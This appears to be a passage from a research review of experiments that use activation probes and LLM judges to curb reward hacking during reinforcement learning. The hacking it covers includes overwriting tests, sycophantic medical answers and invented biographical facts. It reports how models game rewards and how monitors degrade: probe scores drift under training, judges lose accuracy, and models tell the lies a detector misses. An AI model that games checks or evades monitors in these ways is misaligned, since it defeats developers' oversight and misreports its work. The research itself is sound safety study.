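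None of the three runs that used the probe as a penalty learned to cheat, although the probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training. When the 90%-accurate program supplied the penalty, one run in three learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of cheating.

There are simpler explanations. Each of the probe's runs contained at most three cheating responses out of about 51,000, so nearly all its mistakes must have been false alarms. At 80% accuracy, it therefore penalized about a fifth of the honest responses. The degraded program raised false alarms too, but it also missed a tenth of the cheating.

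The difference could also be luck. A method that fails in a third of its runs still succeeds three times in a row about 30% of the time. With the program degraded to 70%, cheating never rose above 20% in any run with a penalty, so on this evidence a worse monitor also did better than the 90% one.

The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating. Used as a penalty, it still gave some protection, though the model learned less about programming. Screening was less reliable, and failed in one run in three with the probe and two in three with the judge. In runs where the model learned to cheat, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. In a few of those runs, the responses seem to have changed in ways that made the monitor less accurate.

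### Ten runs instead of three

The longer follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), is much less favourable to probes. It ran each setting ten times and for twice as many steps. It also replaced the original probe, trained on examples of cheating on similar problems, with one trained on general datasets of deception and sycophancy. This is closer to the position of a developer who does not know in advance how a model will cheat. With a penalty from either the new probe or a larger judge, Qwen3 235B, the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

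A short calculation shows what the monitors had to achieve. Let m be the share of cheating that a monitor misses, f the share of honest responses it wrongly flags, and q the share of problems the model can solve. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 3(1 − m) = 0.5 + 3m

honest work: 0.5 + 3q − 3f

Honest work earns more only if q is greater than m + f. The table applies this to monitors that Wong and colleagues tested before training. (The false-alarm rate in the last row follows from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.)

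| Monitor | Cheating caught | Honest responses flagged | Solve rate above which honesty earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| Truth with random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Probe trained on other data | 51% | 10% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 67% | 4% | 36% |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 67% | 4% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 87% | 5% | 18% |
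| Probe trained on this kind of cheating | 92% | 6% | 13% |

The model initially solved about 20% of the problems, so under most of these monitors, cheating at first earned more reward than trying to solve them. The starting solve rate also helps explain why easier problems reduced cheating. When the model could already solve 49% of its training problems, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to cheat, compared with all of those on the harder set.

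But the calculation does not predict the results well. The 70%-accurate monitor with random errors did at least as well as the Qwen judge, although the judge was 86% accurate and comes out well ahead in the last column. A model can't learn to exploit random errors, because no way of cheating is more likely to escape than any other. A real monitor misses some kinds of cheating more often than others, so training can push the model toward those kinds.

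The two judges with nearly identical error rates also led to different results. Models trained with GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. The more capable judge lost less accuracy during training, which a test on fixed examples could not have revealed.

Judges also shared weaknesses. In three runs against the Qwen judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Part of each drop may have occurred because more of the later responses cheated, and judges make more mistakes on cheating responses. But Kimi K2.5 caught 87% of cheating beforehand, so more frequent cheating can't explain most of its drop. If a developer holds a second output-based judge out of training, its verdicts may therefore be only partly independent of the first judge's.

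### Drift under an ordinary penalty

The probes in the follow-up read the policy's own activations, so they could also fail because training changed their scores for the same text, which cannot happen with a text judge. Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the original and trained models and compared the probe scores, which range from 0 to 1. The probe trained on other data gave scores that were 0.24 lower on average with the trained model, even though no gradient had passed through the probe.

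This is hard to reconcile with the harmfulness experiments, in which a probe used only as a reward stayed accurate. It is also surprising because the policy-gradient formula has no term that directly rewards a change in activations. Because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, an update that makes low-scoring responses more common may also strengthen whatever inside the model lowers the score. The drift was concentrated at the layer the probe read and a nearby one, so general degradation from training is unlikely to explain it.

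The researchers trained the probe for this kind of cheating on three unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, using the same random seeds and so the same order of problems, no cheating broke out and the scores did not drift. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the scores drifted by 0.32. A developer looking only at behaviour would have considered both sets of runs successful, although the second had damaged the probe.

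Wong and colleagues found that larger monitor penalties, relative to the rest of the reward early in training, were associated with less cheating but more drift. When they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers. Screening avoided drift entirely, though models could still cheat in ways the probe had missed from the start.

Screening can fail even with a perfect monitor. In four of ten runs, the model learned to cheat even though the program removed every cheating response from the updates. Some responses that overwrote the tests did not count as cheating, because they also solved the problem or because the overwrite was unsuccessful. Training on these responses could reinforce overwriting tests until the model produced real cheating. The failure came from how cheating was defined, so a probe with the same labels would have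 failed in the same way.

### Sycophancy and invented facts

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more bad responses and used easier training examples. They also switched to a more capable judge or, for probes, replaced penalties with screening.

In the first task, the model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient. The original probe penalty did not reduce sycophancy. Compared with unmonitored training, the improved penalty reduced it by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2. Both reduced sycophancy to about the level of a model trained without the half-point reward.

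The probe did this with an AUROC of only 0.65. In tests beforehand, it caught 75% of the sycophantic responses at the lower threshold, but also flagged 48% of the others. A poor classifier can therefore be a useful filter if the developer can tolerate discarding many good responses.

In the second task, the model wrote short biographies, and the reward counted the amount of detail twice. Without a monitor, the model filled its answers with invented facts, and the share of its claims that a checker could support fell from 23% to 11%. The improved judge reduced the rate of biographies with invented facts by 86 percentage points and raised the share of supported claims to 32%. The improved probe reduced the rate by only 9 points and left the share at 11%. It had caught 68% of these biographies in advance tests but only about 30% during training.

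This result appears to contradict Goodfire's success with hallucination probes, but the designs differed in several ways. Goodfire trained its probes on the same model's answers, ran them on activations from a frozen copy, and used them to reward corrections of particular claims. The biography probe was trained on an existing dataset and ran on activations from the policy as it changed.

### Internal access, accuracy and patterned errors

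Probing a model's internals adds little when the fault is visible in the text. In a small experiment posted on LessWrong in 2026, a researcher trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted one wrong answer, which appeared in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and was copying the hint. A probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint detected every case, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model began to write, the probe did little better than guessing.

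The researcher then changed the checker to require written steps, hoping to produce better-disguised cheating that only a probe could detect. Instead, the model learned to do the sums. This was a toy task with single runs, and the probe played no part in training. But it illustrates why the case for internal signals is hard to test. Experiments need a fault that researchers can verify, and such faults are often visible in the text.

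The larger comparisons have the same limitation, since overwritten tests, sycophantic diagnoses and invented facts all appear in what the model writes. On these faults, a monitor's success seems to have depended more on where its training labels came from than on whether it read the model's internals. The probes that prevented cheating on programming tasks were trained on that kind of cheating, while the probe trained on general deception mostly failed, even though all of them read activations. Goodfire's probes also beat the model's own ratings of its corrections, but only the probes were trained on a stronger model's labels.

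The evidence for simplicity as an explanation is weaker. The 2025 linear probe did well in three runs, but in early experiments for the follow-up, Wong and colleagues found that the simplest kinds of probe were too sensitive to superficial features of a response, and they switched to a more flexible design. A probe may fail if it relies on even one false rule that the policy can easily exploit.

Once a monitor is reasonably accurate, the pattern of its errors seems to matter most. A monitor with random errors can be wrong 30% of the time and still match a judge that is wrong 14% of the time. FAR's lie-detector experiments are consistent with this, since models learned to tell the lies that the detector missed even when lying did not increase reward on average. Probes and judges both make systematic errors, and the errors of a probe on the policy may also change during training.

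To compare these signals directly, researchers could use the same labels to train an output-based reward model, a probe on a frozen copy of the policy and a probe on the policy itself. They could then optimize a model against each, holding everything else constant, and plot true reward against KL divergence. The test could show an advantage for internal signals where they are most needed only if the researchers knew of a fault that does not show in the model's text, such as a false belief they had trained the model to hold and hide.
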